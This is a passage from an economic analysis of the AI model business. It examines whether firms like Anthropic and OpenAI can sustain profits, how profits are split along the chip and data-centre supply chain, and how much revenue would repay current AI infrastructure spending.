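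Customers' data might also improve the model itself. Goldstein and Salib describe, but dispute, the argument that more users produce more training data, which leads to better models and then more users. Something like this helped Google beat Microsoft in search. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that it will work as well for models. Corporate contracts usually forbid the model company to train on the customer's data, and the gap in scale between the leaders and the open-weight developers is much smaller than the gap between Google and Microsoft was. They think it might work for coding, however. Narayanan and Kapur add that one willing customer in each industry would be enough to start the cycle.

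Brand matters more than Paterson expected. He doubted that anyone could be loyal to a product that returns text, but when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, so many users protested that it brought the model back. Reputation also matters for work that buyers can't easily check, such as legal advice. But many of ChatGPT's loyal users don't pay, which limits what their loyalty is worth to OpenAI. And OpenAI's better-known name didn't stop first-time business buyers from turning to Anthropic in early 2026.

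### Using AI to build better AI

Anthropic's plan relies most on using Claude to speed up research. Mowshowitz identifies "closing the loop", or having AI do more and more of the work of building the next AI, as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies tend to word such warnings strongly because a prospectus has to list whatever could go wrong, but few present a research method as a condition of staying in business.

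Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. That figure doesn't measure how much faster research goes, because choosing experiments and waiting for chips also take time.

Faster research makes a company more profitable only if its rivals don't get faster too. In the formula above, gross profit depends on quality relative to rivals. If AI doubles everyone's rate of progress, customers get better models and the companies' profits stay the same. Profits could even fall if AI makes it easier to turn money into quality, as in the case where a 1% better model takes 2.7% more research instead of 4%, because the companies would then spend more of their gross profit on research.

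For one company to pull away, its AI would have to become much better at research than its rivals' AI, and stay that way. Narayanan and Kapur consider such a jump highly implausible. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* takes the possibility more seriously. Among the features that could produce lasting leadership, it lists self-improving AI and companies giving only selected customers access to their best models.

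According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says that it will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Sutton's theory explains why slowing down alone would be costly for a company. It also implies that a shared limit on research spending would raise profits. If the three companies in the example all held research to $3 billion, and customers spent as much as before, each would keep $7 billion instead of $3.3 billion.

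### Amodei's case for lasting margins

In his February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei argued that the industry will settle at three or four companies that all make money. He said monopolies like Facebook usually come from network effects, where each user makes the service more valuable to the others, while industries with a few companies form because they are expensive to enter. In cloud computing, for example, three or four providers share the market because a newcomer needs enormous capital and a lot of skill. Even a newcomer with $100 billion would be betting that it could match everything the existing companies had learned, and its entry would lower the margins that had attracted it. He said margins in such industries "are not astronomical, but they're not zero."

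He used Cournot's theory to explain why competition among three firms doesn't push margins to zero. He also expects models to be less alike than cloud services, since Claude, GPT and Gemini differ in style and in the kinds of coding they do well.

Patel objected that three leading companies already existed and weren't making a profit. Amodei again blamed the rising cost of each new model. Once that cost levels off, he expects research to take a smaller share of computing than the gross margin on serving customers, which would leave a profit. He is relying on diminishing returns to research. In Sutton's theory, this is the case where progress is expensive and the companies keep some of their gross profit.

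In Amodei's example, a company earns $3 of revenue per dollar of inference and uses half of its compute for research. Anthropic's later accounts show a higher margin but also stronger competition. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned about $7 per dollar of inference but put about three-quarters of its compute into research and other uses. If it had put in only half, it would have made about $5 billion more that quarter, but it might have fallen behind.

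The comparison with the cloud leaves out how hard it is for cloud customers to switch providers. Most model customers can switch with much less work. Memory chips are also a difficult case for Amodei's argument, because only three big makers remain and they still lose heavily in some years.

Amodei himself raised the counterargument that if AI models learn to build other models, that ability could spread through the economy and leave no company with an advantage. He thinks this would happen to every industry at once, and only in the distant future. Patel replied that AI research depends unusually heavily on raw intelligence, which would then be abundant, and that new techniques in AI already spread faster than almost any other technology.

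### How long does a lead last?

The OECD tracks which developers offer the best quality at any given price, and finds that a place on this list lasts "only a few months". The number of developers on the list rose from two to eight in three years. Some of those eight are there because their models are cheap, so OpenAI and Anthropic each have fewer than seven rivals for the most demanding work.

A company can also stay ahead even if competitors quickly overtake each of its models. Nicolas compares the business to a race rather than a castle to defend, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI together took 86% of corporate AI spending in 2026, up from 67% a year earlier. On this view, the lead goes to whichever company releases the next model in time.

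Garicano and Saa-Requejo agree that the companies have to keep racing, but are gloomier about the outcome. They write that the companies "cannot stop and harvest", because rivals catch up as soon as progress slows. Their example is the British company EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed rescuing because it had spent the scanner's revenue on staying ahead. Economists have also blamed EMI's weak sales and service network, since rivals such as General Electric already had strong ones. Google and Microsoft have a similar advantage over younger model companies.

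The best test so far is the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI took in $13.1 billion, almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. The table shows both companies' revenue through 2026, with OpenAI's figures for the first two quarters calculated from its reported growth.

| 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's revenue divided by OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | About 5.7 | 0.8 |
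| April to June | 11.6 | About 6.7 | 1.7 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The table overstates Anthropic's lead because the two companies count cloud sales differently, but Anthropic still overtook OpenAI in half a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic used to be the Pepsi to OpenAI's Coke but had become the Coke "for now". Their ranking has been less stable than that of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, which don't change places that quickly.

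Then Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked three Opus releases in a row, Fable's data retention put off some customers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that AI use drops in the summer.

The timing doesn't support Astra as the main cause. OpenAI released it on 3 September, less than a month before the quarter ended. OpenAI's recovery had already begun by July, when, according to 凤凰网, its finance chief told staff that annualized revenue had grown more in one month than in the whole second quarter. Some slowdown was also unavoidable, because another quarter of 144% growth would have required $28 billion of revenue.

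Anthropic's lead in revenue held up better than its lead in quality. It took in 1.7 times as much as OpenAI in the third quarter, and the gap widened from about $5 billion to $7 billion. Rivals' better models slowed Anthropic's growth but did not reduce its existing sales. OpenAI had likewise kept growing after losing first place. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter, but Sacra's estimate of $80 billion a year at the end of October suggests growth of about 7% a month since mid-August, roughly half the third quarter's pace.

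So far this evidence comes entirely from a growing market. A company with the second-best model can still sell more each quarter while new customers keep arriving and chips are scarce. Nobody has seen how such a company does when customers' spending levels off. Because a company can lose its lead within two quarters, that lead is also a weak reason to sign compute contracts that run into the 2030s.

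### Rivals that don't need the money

Sutton's theory assumes that companies stay out of a market, or leave it, when they can't cover their research costs. Google and Meta can stay even if their models don't cover those costs, because they can pay for them out of advertising. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. By comparison, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total.

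The owners of state-owned airlines may put up with losses for the sake of national prestige or better connections, and the planes they keep flying lower the fares other airlines can charge. In the example above, the three model companies keep $3.3 billion each because a fourth would lose money and stays out. If the fourth has a rich owner who will accept losses, it enters and all four lose $0.7 billion. The fourth company makes the industry unprofitable without having a better model or a lower price than the others.

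Google has a good reason to accept a poor return on Gemini, since a better chatbot elsewhere could take users away from its search engine. Narayanan and Kapur note that when Google includes Gemini in office software that a business already pays for, the AI appears to cost nothing extra, which is hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to match.

So far Google hasn't behaved much like a subsidized airline. It has raised its prices, and its AI brings in money in other parts of its business. According to 凤凰网, Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% in the second quarter, mainly from AI products for businesses, and its operating margin rose from 17.8% to 32.9% in a year.

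Money also does less to make a company competitive in frontier models than in air travel. A government can buy planes and hire crews to create an airline that can take passengers from any other. Garicano and Saa-Requejo observed in May 2026 that Meta and xAI, the developer of Grok, were struggling to keep up despite almost unlimited resources. By October, though, xAI, now part of SpaceX, was quickly gaining business customers.

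xAI is the closest match to a state-owned airline. It had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, while Grok brought in about $350 million, and it was spending about $1 billion a month on infrastructure. The rent that Anthropic now pays SpaceX for computing would more than cover that.

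## Who keeps the profit along the AI supply chain?

SpaceX passes part of Anthropic's rent on to Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and Nvidia passes part of that on to the factories that make them. In autumn 2026 the companies furthest from the customer were making the most money. Out of each dollar of sales, Nvidia kept 67 cents as operating profit and the memory maker SK hynix kept 80 cents, while Anthropic lost 3 cents. Profits are less lopsided in aviation, where most suppliers do better than the airlines but the aircraft makers often lose money too.

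### One customer's dollar

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, paid to the companies that own the machines, and 45 cents on everything else.

The table shows where the dollar goes from there. As in the estimate of Anthropic's return on capital, it assumes that 60% of the rent recovers the cost of the data centre, 30% pays the investors who funded it, and 10% covers electricity and upkeep. It also assumes that Nvidia supplies all the chips and related equipment, which make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. Nvidia doesn't say how much it pays each supplier, so the 2.5 cents each for TSMC and the memory maker are guesses. The profit shares for those three companies come from their latest results.

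| Cents from one dollar | Receives | Spends | Keeps as operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100 | 103 | −3 |
| Owner of the machines | 58 | 41 | 17 |
| Nvidia | 28 | 9 | 19 |
| TSMC | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Memory maker | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Power company | About 2 | Most of it | Less than 1 |

The owner of the machines and Nvidia keep similar amounts of profit, but the owner needs far more capital. It has to buy about $1.74 of equipment to collect 58 cents a year in rent, so its 17 cents of profit is a 10% return before tax. Nvidia has no chip factories, and in October 2025 it had about 70 cents of assets for each dollar of yearly sales. At that ratio, it would need only about 20 cents of assets to make its 19 cents.

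Power companies receive only a small share of a data centre's rent. Parekh puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $50 billion or more. If the yearly rent is a third of that, it is about $17 billion. Running at full power all year at $80 per megawatt-hour, the data centre would use about $0.7 billion of electricity, or 4% of the rent. A shortage of power can still be expensive, because chips without power earn nothing. This helps the owners of sites that already have large grid connections, such as the former bitcoin miners that now build data centres for Anthropic.

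The table simplifies the timing of payments. Nvidia gets paid when a company buys its chips, often years before customers have paid enough to cover them. So while companies are building quickly, Nvidia receives much more than customers' payments would suggest. Its sales in one quarter were more than four times those of OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Margins and returns

| Company | Period | Gross margin | Operating margin |
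|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October 2026 | 74.8% | 67% |
| TSMC | July to September 2026 | 66.4% | 58.7% |
| SK hynix | July to September 2026 | Over 80% | 80% |
| Google Cloud | April to June 2026 | Not published | 32.9% |
| AWS | January to March 2025 | Not published | 39.5% |

Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter. TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*. Its gross margin fell from the previous quarter because it was shipping more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, but taxes and charges outside its operations took more than half of that profit, leaving a net profit of 39.8 trillion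 won (SK hynix, 2026).

Nvidia earns a very high return on capital. In the quarter to October 2025 it made an operating profit of $36.0 billion, or about $114 billion a year after tax at 21%. That is 71% of its total assets, which were about $161 billion at the end of the quarter. Its return on invested capital, the usual measure, would be higher still because invested capital leaves out cash and some other items.

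TSMC owns its factories, so it needs much more capital. In 2023 it made a profit of roughly NT$838 billion, a return of about 26% on its shareholders' capital. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it made NT$763 billion. Even if shareholders' capital has doubled since 2023, a full year of profit at that rate would be a return of about 47%.

AWS's return is the easiest to measure among the cloud providers because Amazon publishes the assets AWS uses. In 2024 AWS made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on assets that averaged about $132 billion, a return of 24% after tax. That was before the largest part of the AI building boom, and the return will fall if Amazon's new data centres earn a lower return than its old ones.

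If SK hynix repeated its third-quarter profit for a year, it would earn more than 10% on any amount of capital below about $2 trillion. But memory prices rise and fall sharply. In 2023 the company made an operating loss of about 7.7 trillion won, as much as it earned in nine days at its 2026 rate.

SK hynix says that long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). It expects the shortage to last through 2030. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) suggests that, for now, contracts are replacing the industry's usual boom and bust. These contracts would protect SK hynix from a brief drop in demand, but memory makers were also optimistic at earlier peaks, and customers who signed during a shortage will have a strong reason to renegotiate if prices collapse.

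### Is Nvidia more powerful than Airbus?

In *Building LLMs is probably not going be a brilliant business*, Paterson argues that Nvidia has far more power over model companies than Airbus or Boeing has over airlines. As an example of how a supplier uses such power, he says that when an airline becomes more efficient, Airbus notices and takes the gain the next time the service contract is renewed.

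Nvidia kept 67% of its sales as operating profit, while aircraft and engine makers together made an economic loss in 2024. There are two large aircraft makers, but they sell to airlines that have little money and will wait years for a plane. Nvidia sells to some of the richest companies in the world, which in 2026 wanted more chips than they could get.

But Anthropic's accounts don't show suppliers taking its gains. Parekh finds that Anthropic's revenue grew 1,368% between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while its compute costs grew 300%. If Paterson's account of Airbus applied to Anthropic, compute costs would have risen nearly as fast as revenue.

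The third quarter fits Paterson better. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts, so owners of spare capacity charged more when Anthropic couldn't wait for compute. Long-term contracts had protected it from these higher prices in the first half of the year. Suppliers seem to have the most power over a model company that has underestimated its own growth.

Nvidia also depends on suppliers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing, reports that its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter. Expensive memory or the cost of introducing a new generation of chips could explain this. If demand for AI falls, Nvidia will still be committed to buying a great deal from companies such as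 TSMC and SK hynix, just as Anthropic is committed to renting from cloud providers.

### Google's and Amazon's own chips

Paterson's premise that every model company depends on Nvidia was too strong even when he wrote it, because Google trained Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. Anthropic now rents several kinds of chip. The table lists Anthropic's largest commitments. The figures for the two Google contracts come from the prospectus, and the rest come from an earlier draft, as Parekh reports them.

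| Supplier | Commitment | Who designs most of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom, five-year leases of TPU systems | About $161 billion | Google |
| Google Cloud | About $115 billion | Google |
| AWS | $110 billion | Amazon |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller clouds | Up to $86 billion | Nvidia |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Nvidia |

The last column simplifies, because Google and Amazon also rent out Nvidia chips. If it is roughly right, Nvidia designs the chips behind less than a quarter of this total.

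The leases through Broadcom alone come to about $32 billion a year, while Anthropic's spending on all its compute was running at $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Broadcom helps Google turn its designs into finished chips, which Google now lets other companies use outside its own cloud. This makes Google a more direct rival to Nvidia.

Cheaper chips could make Anthropic profitable. Suppose a Google or Amazon chip does the same work as an Nvidia chip and costs 30% less. Chips are 80% of the cost of the equipment, and 90% of the rent pays for the equipment, so the rent could fall by 0.9 × 0.8 × 30%, or about 22%. That would save Anthropic 12.5 cents per dollar of revenue, enough to turn a loss of 3 cents into a profit of about 9.

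Anthropic gets the full saving from cheaper chips only if their owner passes it on, and during a shortage the owner has little reason to. If a customer would otherwise pay $100 for Nvidia chips, Google can charge $95 for chips that cost it much less to provide and keep most of the difference. Competition lowers the price further once several suppliers have spare chips.

So far the alternatives haven't reduced Nvidia's gross margin, which was 73.4% in the quarter to October 2025 and 74.8% a year later, but they may have reduced its sales. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from other buyers, including smaller clouds. Sales to the other buyers grew 195% in a year, while total data-centre revenue grew 110%, so sales to hyperscalers must have grown about 71%. The difference may be partly because Google and Amazon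 can use their own chips instead, and most of the smaller buyers can't. This is weak evidence of lost sales, because the smaller clouds also started from a much lower level.

A model company that stops buying Nvidia's chips still depends on many of the same suppliers. TSMC makes Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and all these chips need the fast memory that SK hynix and its two main rivals make.

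Anthropic also competes with Google, which sells Gemini. Parekh reports that Anthropic wanted more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide, and that Anthropic says these partners increasingly see it as a competitor. Airbus doesn't run an airline, and airlines don't have to rely on a rival for most of their planes. Google has reasons to keep Anthropic supplied, since it earns money from the chips, the cloud service and its shares in Anthropic. But in a shortage, Google could give its own models priority for chips.

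### Owners who rent compute out

Airlines lease many of their planes for years at a time from companies such as AerCap, which buy them from manufacturers. These companies can borrow more cheaply than most airlines, and when one airline fails they can move its planes to another. Leasing companies have earned more than their cost of capital in most of the years with available figures.

SpaceX now does something similar with AI chips. It made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after a loss of $143 million in the second, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Revenue from its AI business nearly tripled to $7.56 billion, which includes rent from Anthropic and Google for compute and revenue from its own model, Grok. Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month would account for about half of the AI revenue if Anthropic paid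 the full amount all quarter.

Most of SpaceX's profit came from a division made up mainly of Starlink, its satellite internet business, but its AI business probably explains most of the improvement since the second quarter. The Starlink division made $2.37 billion, or 85% of the total. Its profit had nearly doubled in a year, from about $1.2 billion. If it made at least that much in the second quarter, it contributed no more than $1.2 billion of the $2.9 billion improvement. The launch business grew only 6% in a year, which leaves AI as the likeliest source of the rest. The Associated Press' *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses* (2026) credits both the satellites and the leasing.

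SpaceX's profit also excludes most of what it spent. It put $19.6 billion into equipment and buildings in the quarter, more than its revenue, but accountants spread that cost over the life of the assets. If $15 billion of it went on chips that last five years, they would add $0.75 billion to costs each quarter for five years. Four quarters of such spending would add $3 billion a quarter, which is more than the operating profit. Gerut cites analysts who expect SpaceX's capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

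Renting out equipment is riskier for SpaceX than for an aircraft lessor. A plane lasts 25 years or more, and its second customer will pay nearly as much as its first, while an AI chip loses most of its value in about five years. The 90-day notice period in SpaceX's contract with Anthropic adds to the risk. Rent of $15 billion a year implies about $45 billion of equipment, and Anthropic could leave after paying about $4 billion. While chips are scarce, SpaceX could find another customer at a similar price, and it could threaten to do so if Anthropic asked for a discount. In a glut, Anthropic would have more bargaining power.

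Anthropic has pushed some other risks onto its suppliers. According to Parekh, the data-centre company Cipher agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns on a Texas site for Fluidstack, which is building it for Anthropic. Airlines rarely persuade a lessor to take this much risk. But under the largest cloud contracts, Anthropic has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity.

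### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Nvidia also buys shares in companies that use its chips. It took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024, as Paterson noted. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. At the same time, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia systems.

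If Nvidia invests the full amount, and Microsoft's costs are like those in the table above, the money moves like this:

1. Nvidia pays Anthropic $10 billion and receives shares.
2. Anthropic pays Microsoft $30 billion for computing over several years.
3. Microsoft spends 60% of that, or $18 billion, on data centres, of which $14.4 billion goes to Nvidia.
4. Nvidia records $14.4 billion of sales and about $9.6 billion of operating profit, and it still owns the shares.

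Nvidia supplied up to $10 billion of the $14.4 billion that customers spent. It records that money as an investment, not as a cost of those sales. A reader who sees only the sales might think the money was all the customers' own.

Nvidia's investment in Anthropic inflates demand only to the extent that Anthropic would have bought less without it. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available in September 2026, so it could easily have paid for the computing itself. The investment is also small next to Nvidia's sales, which pass $10 billion every eight days. OpenAI is a harder case because its adjusted loss was larger than its revenue, so it can keep buying compute at this rate only while investors, including Nvidia, keep funding it.

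Some of the equipment makers that supplied phone companies around 2000 lent their customers money to buy the equipment. When those customers went bankrupt, manufacturers such as Lucent lost both the loans and the future sales. Nvidia would similarly lose both its investment and future sales if a customer it had invested in failed, though, unlike a lender, it would share in the gains if the customer did well.

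Adding up the "AI revenue" of several companies also makes demand look larger, because it counts the same dollar more than once. In the table above, one dollar from a customer appears as revenue at Anthropic, the data-centre owner, Nvidia, TSMC and the memory maker, for a total of about $1.91. This happens in every supply chain and doesn't mean that anyone is hiding anything.

In November 2026, American newspapers reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was looking into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Its precise focus isn't public, so the inquiry isn't evidence that Nvidia has misreported its investments in customers.

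### What the users get

Customers have gained a lot from falling prices. In October 2026, for example, Ramp's average token price fell 21%, and businesses gained between $21 and $27 for each $100 they had spent in September. The lower figure is their saving on the number of tokens they bought in September. The higher figure is their saving on all the tokens they bought in October, which cost about $101 and would have cost $128 at the old price. It is an upper limit because they wouldn't have bought all of those tokens at the old price.

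That is far more than the gross profit of about $3 that a seller with Anthropic's margin would have lost. The calculation overstates the gain if some customers switched to smaller, less capable models, since switching also lowers the average price per token.

Customers gain from more than price cuts, because many of them would pay much more than they do. The hypothetical coding job described earlier cost $5.75 on Claude Fable 5.1. If it saves one hour of work by a programmer who costs $100 an hour, the employer keeps about 94% of the value and Anthropic receives the other 6% as revenue. That 6% also has to cover Anthropic's costs, so Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2% doesn't seem out of line with this example.

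The employer may not keep its share for long. Suppose a translation agency charges $100 for a document that costs it $80 in staff time, and a model cuts that cost to $20. At first the agency's profit rises from $20 to $80. Then its rivals start using the same model and charge $60, and later $30. Most of the saving ends up with the customers. Any competitor can rent the same model, so a business keeps the benefit only if it has some other advantage that stops competitors from copying it.

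Airline passengers got much of the benefit of cheaper flying in the same way, but fares have fallen far more slowly than the price of a given level of AI ability.

Free chatbot users get the largest discount, and at OpenAI investors have been paying for it. When investors stop, free users will get less unless advertising covers the cost. Businesses that buy tokens, however, can expect to keep the part of the price cuts that came from cheaper inference.

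## How much revenue would repay the money being spent?

Customers have kept much of the value of language models so far, partly at investors' expense. Since 2023, analysts have estimated how much customers would have to spend for investors to earn a return. Their estimates range from $650 billion a year to $6 trillion, depending mostly on how much they expect companies to build and how long they expect the chips to last.

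### Cahn's $600 billion question

David Cahn's estimate starts from Nvidia's yearly sales. He doubles them because energy, buildings and backup generators make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result because he assumes the business that rents out the chips needs a 50% margin. By this estimate, end customers have to spend $400 for every $100 of chips that Nvidia sells.

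In September 2023 the revenue needed to repay the spending came to $200 billion. By June 2024, when Sequoia Capital published the version that made the question famous, Nvidia's sales were heading for about $150 billion a year and the revenue needed had risen to $600 billion. Cahn generously assumed that Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta would each earn $10 billion a year from AI, and several other companies $5 billion each. That still left a gap of $500 billion.

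*AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raises the estimate of the revenue needed to $1.5 trillion, or about $3 trillion for everything companies have built since ChatGPT appeared. These totals cover the whole life of the equipment. If chips last five years, $1.5 trillion is $300 billion a year. But companies buy new chips every year. If they kept spending $750 billion a year, the amount forecasters expect the largest cloud companies to spend in 2026, after five years customers would be paying for five years' worth of chips at once, and the bill would reach $1.5 trillion a year.

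Cahn thinks his formula now underestimates the revenue needed, because it leaves out the rising price of memory and the chips that Google and Amazon design. The formula also treats a dollar of revenue in the sixth year as equal to a dollar in the first, although investors want to be paid for waiting.

In 2024 he expected companies to stockpile chips until demand fell. But chips were scarce in 2026, and he now sees a clearer way to earn the money back through AI that writes software.

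### A small data centre

A fuller estimate works like a mortgage: it asks what yearly payment would return the investors' money with interest. Suppose a company spends $150 million on a data centre, $100 million of it on chips and other computing equipment and $50 million on buildings and power. That is the split in Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution. Suppose also that:

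- the buildings last 20 years;
- investors want 10% a year;
- electricity, staff and upkeep cost $6 million a year;
- the tenant is a model company that spends half its revenue on compute, roughly as Anthropic did in the middle of 2026.

| $ million a year | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Repaying the chips, with a 10% return | 40 | 23 |
| Repaying the buildings, with a 10% return | 6 | 6 |
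| Running costs | 6 | 6 |
| Rent the owner needs | 52 | 35 |
| Revenue the model company needs | 104 | 70 |

If the chips last half as long, customers have to pay about 50% more each year. The required return matters less. If investors accepted 6% instead of 10%, the six-year figure would fall only from $70 million to $61 million.

### How long does a chip earn money?

Accountants spread the cost of a chip over its expected life, which each company chooses. Around 2020, three or four years was normal for a server. By 2025 Microsoft and Alphabet were using six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon instead cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, because AI was making equipment obsolete faster.

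Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Skeptics still use this figure, including Anomaly Investments in *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*.

If a company buys $120 billion of chips, it records an expense of $20 billion a year if it spreads the cost over six years, or $40 billion a year over three. Choosing six years therefore raises reported profit by $20 billion in each of the first three years, but doesn't change how much cash the company spends. If the chips stop earning after three years, a company using the six-year schedule has to write off the remaining $60 billion at once.

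Nvidia replied that its customers assume chip lifetimes of four to six years, in line with their experience, and that chips it released in 2020 were still heavily used. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* accepts that long accounting lives overstate current profits if servers lose their value sooner, but says the size of any shortfall is disputed.

A chip can be in constant use and still be a bad investment. In 2024 Cahn noted that Nvidia's next chip would be 2.5 times as good for 25% more money. The same work would then cost half as much on the new chip, so unless chips are scarce, the rent on the old one has to fall by about half. Two such generations would cut the rent to a quarter, and three to an eighth. The owner would still keep the old chip running, because electricity and upkeep come to only about a tenth of a new chip's rent. It could be fully booked in its sixth year without ever having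 repaid its price.

Rents are therefore better evidence than age. An hour on Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, could cost $8 in 2023 and about $2 by late 2025. Suppose a chip and its share of a server cost $35,000, customers rent it 80% of the time, and running it costs $4,000 a year. At a 10% return, the owner gets the money back after:

- 2.4 years at $3 an hour
- 4.5 years at $2 an hour
- 8.1 years at $1.50 an hour

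Chip rents recovered in 2026 during a shortage, which supports the companies' view over Burry's. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a shortage raises rents on old chips as well as new ones. The companies' view will face a harder test when the data centres now under construction open.

Model companies that rent their chips don't record this depreciation, but they face the same risk if their leases run into the 2030s, as some of Anthropic's do.

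### The 2026 estimates

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, made the most quoted recent estimate in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026). They looked at six companies that own most of the computing capacity: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. These companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion in revenue from it.

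Bernstein and Cummings do the mortgage calculation on a larger scale. They take each year's spending as given, assume that chips earn money for five or six years, and solve for the revenue that would repay the spending after the cost of capital. To break even on what they have already spent, the six companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years. To earn as much as they do on their existing businesses, they need $3.8 trillion. Forecasters expect them to spend $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, and including that spending raises the revenue needed to between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years. The lower figure is about equal to the six companies' total revenue over the past ten years.

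Bernstein and Cummings's follow-up, *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (2026), reports that Callum Williams of The Economist compared several independent estimates. According to all of them, companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what they earn now.

Other analysts have reached very different totals. The highest comes from Udinmwen (2026), in *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year*, and the lowest is JPMorgan's, in The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*. Between them are the consulting firm Bain's estimate from September 2025, in Bloomberg's *An $800 Billion Revenue Shortfall Threatens AI Future, Bain Says* (2025), and Van Nieuwerburgh's, in Brown's *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (2026).

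| Estimate | Revenue needed | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan (The Economist) | $650 billion a year | $5 trillion of spending up to 2030 |
| Bain (Bloomberg) | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | Enough computing to meet expected demand |
| Williams's comparison (Bernstein and Cummings) | $2.4–3.0 trillion a year by 2030 | Planned AI spending |
| Van Nieuwerburgh (Brown) | $3.7 trillion a year within six years | $10.3 trillion up to 2032, with a 10% return |
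| Udinmwen | $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Spending that is heading for $1.5 trillion a year |

JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year is hard to reconcile with short-lived chips. At a 10% return, that revenue would repay $5 trillion only if the equipment lasted about 15 years and cost nothing to run.

The agreement among the estimates Williams compares is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts who start from the same spending forecasts and similar chip lifetimes will get similar answers. The multiple of "five to six times" also depends on what counts as AI revenue today, and it implies about $500 billion a year. By Bernstein and Cummings's own figures, the six companies' AI revenue is about $180 billion, which would have to grow 13-fold to reach $2.4 trillion.

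The estimates also differ in whose revenue they count. Cahn counts what the final customers pay, while Bernstein and Cummings count what the owners of the data centres receive. If Anthropic pays Google $50 for computing, the $50 counts towards Google's target, but Anthropic may need $100 from its customers to afford it.

### Has revenue kept up?

The strongest reply is that AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye) points out that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

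Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. In June 2026 PitchBook forecast 2026 revenue of between $35 billion and $44 billion. Anthropic had recorded $33.2 billion by the end of September. At the $80 billion annual rate that Sacra estimates for the end of October, the last quarter would add $20 billion, for a total of about $53 billion.

Some of the evidence for a bubble is also already out of date. Bernstein and Cummings note that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue and OpenAI $1.60, more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic was losing 3 cents per dollar of revenue, while OpenAI was still losing more than a dollar.

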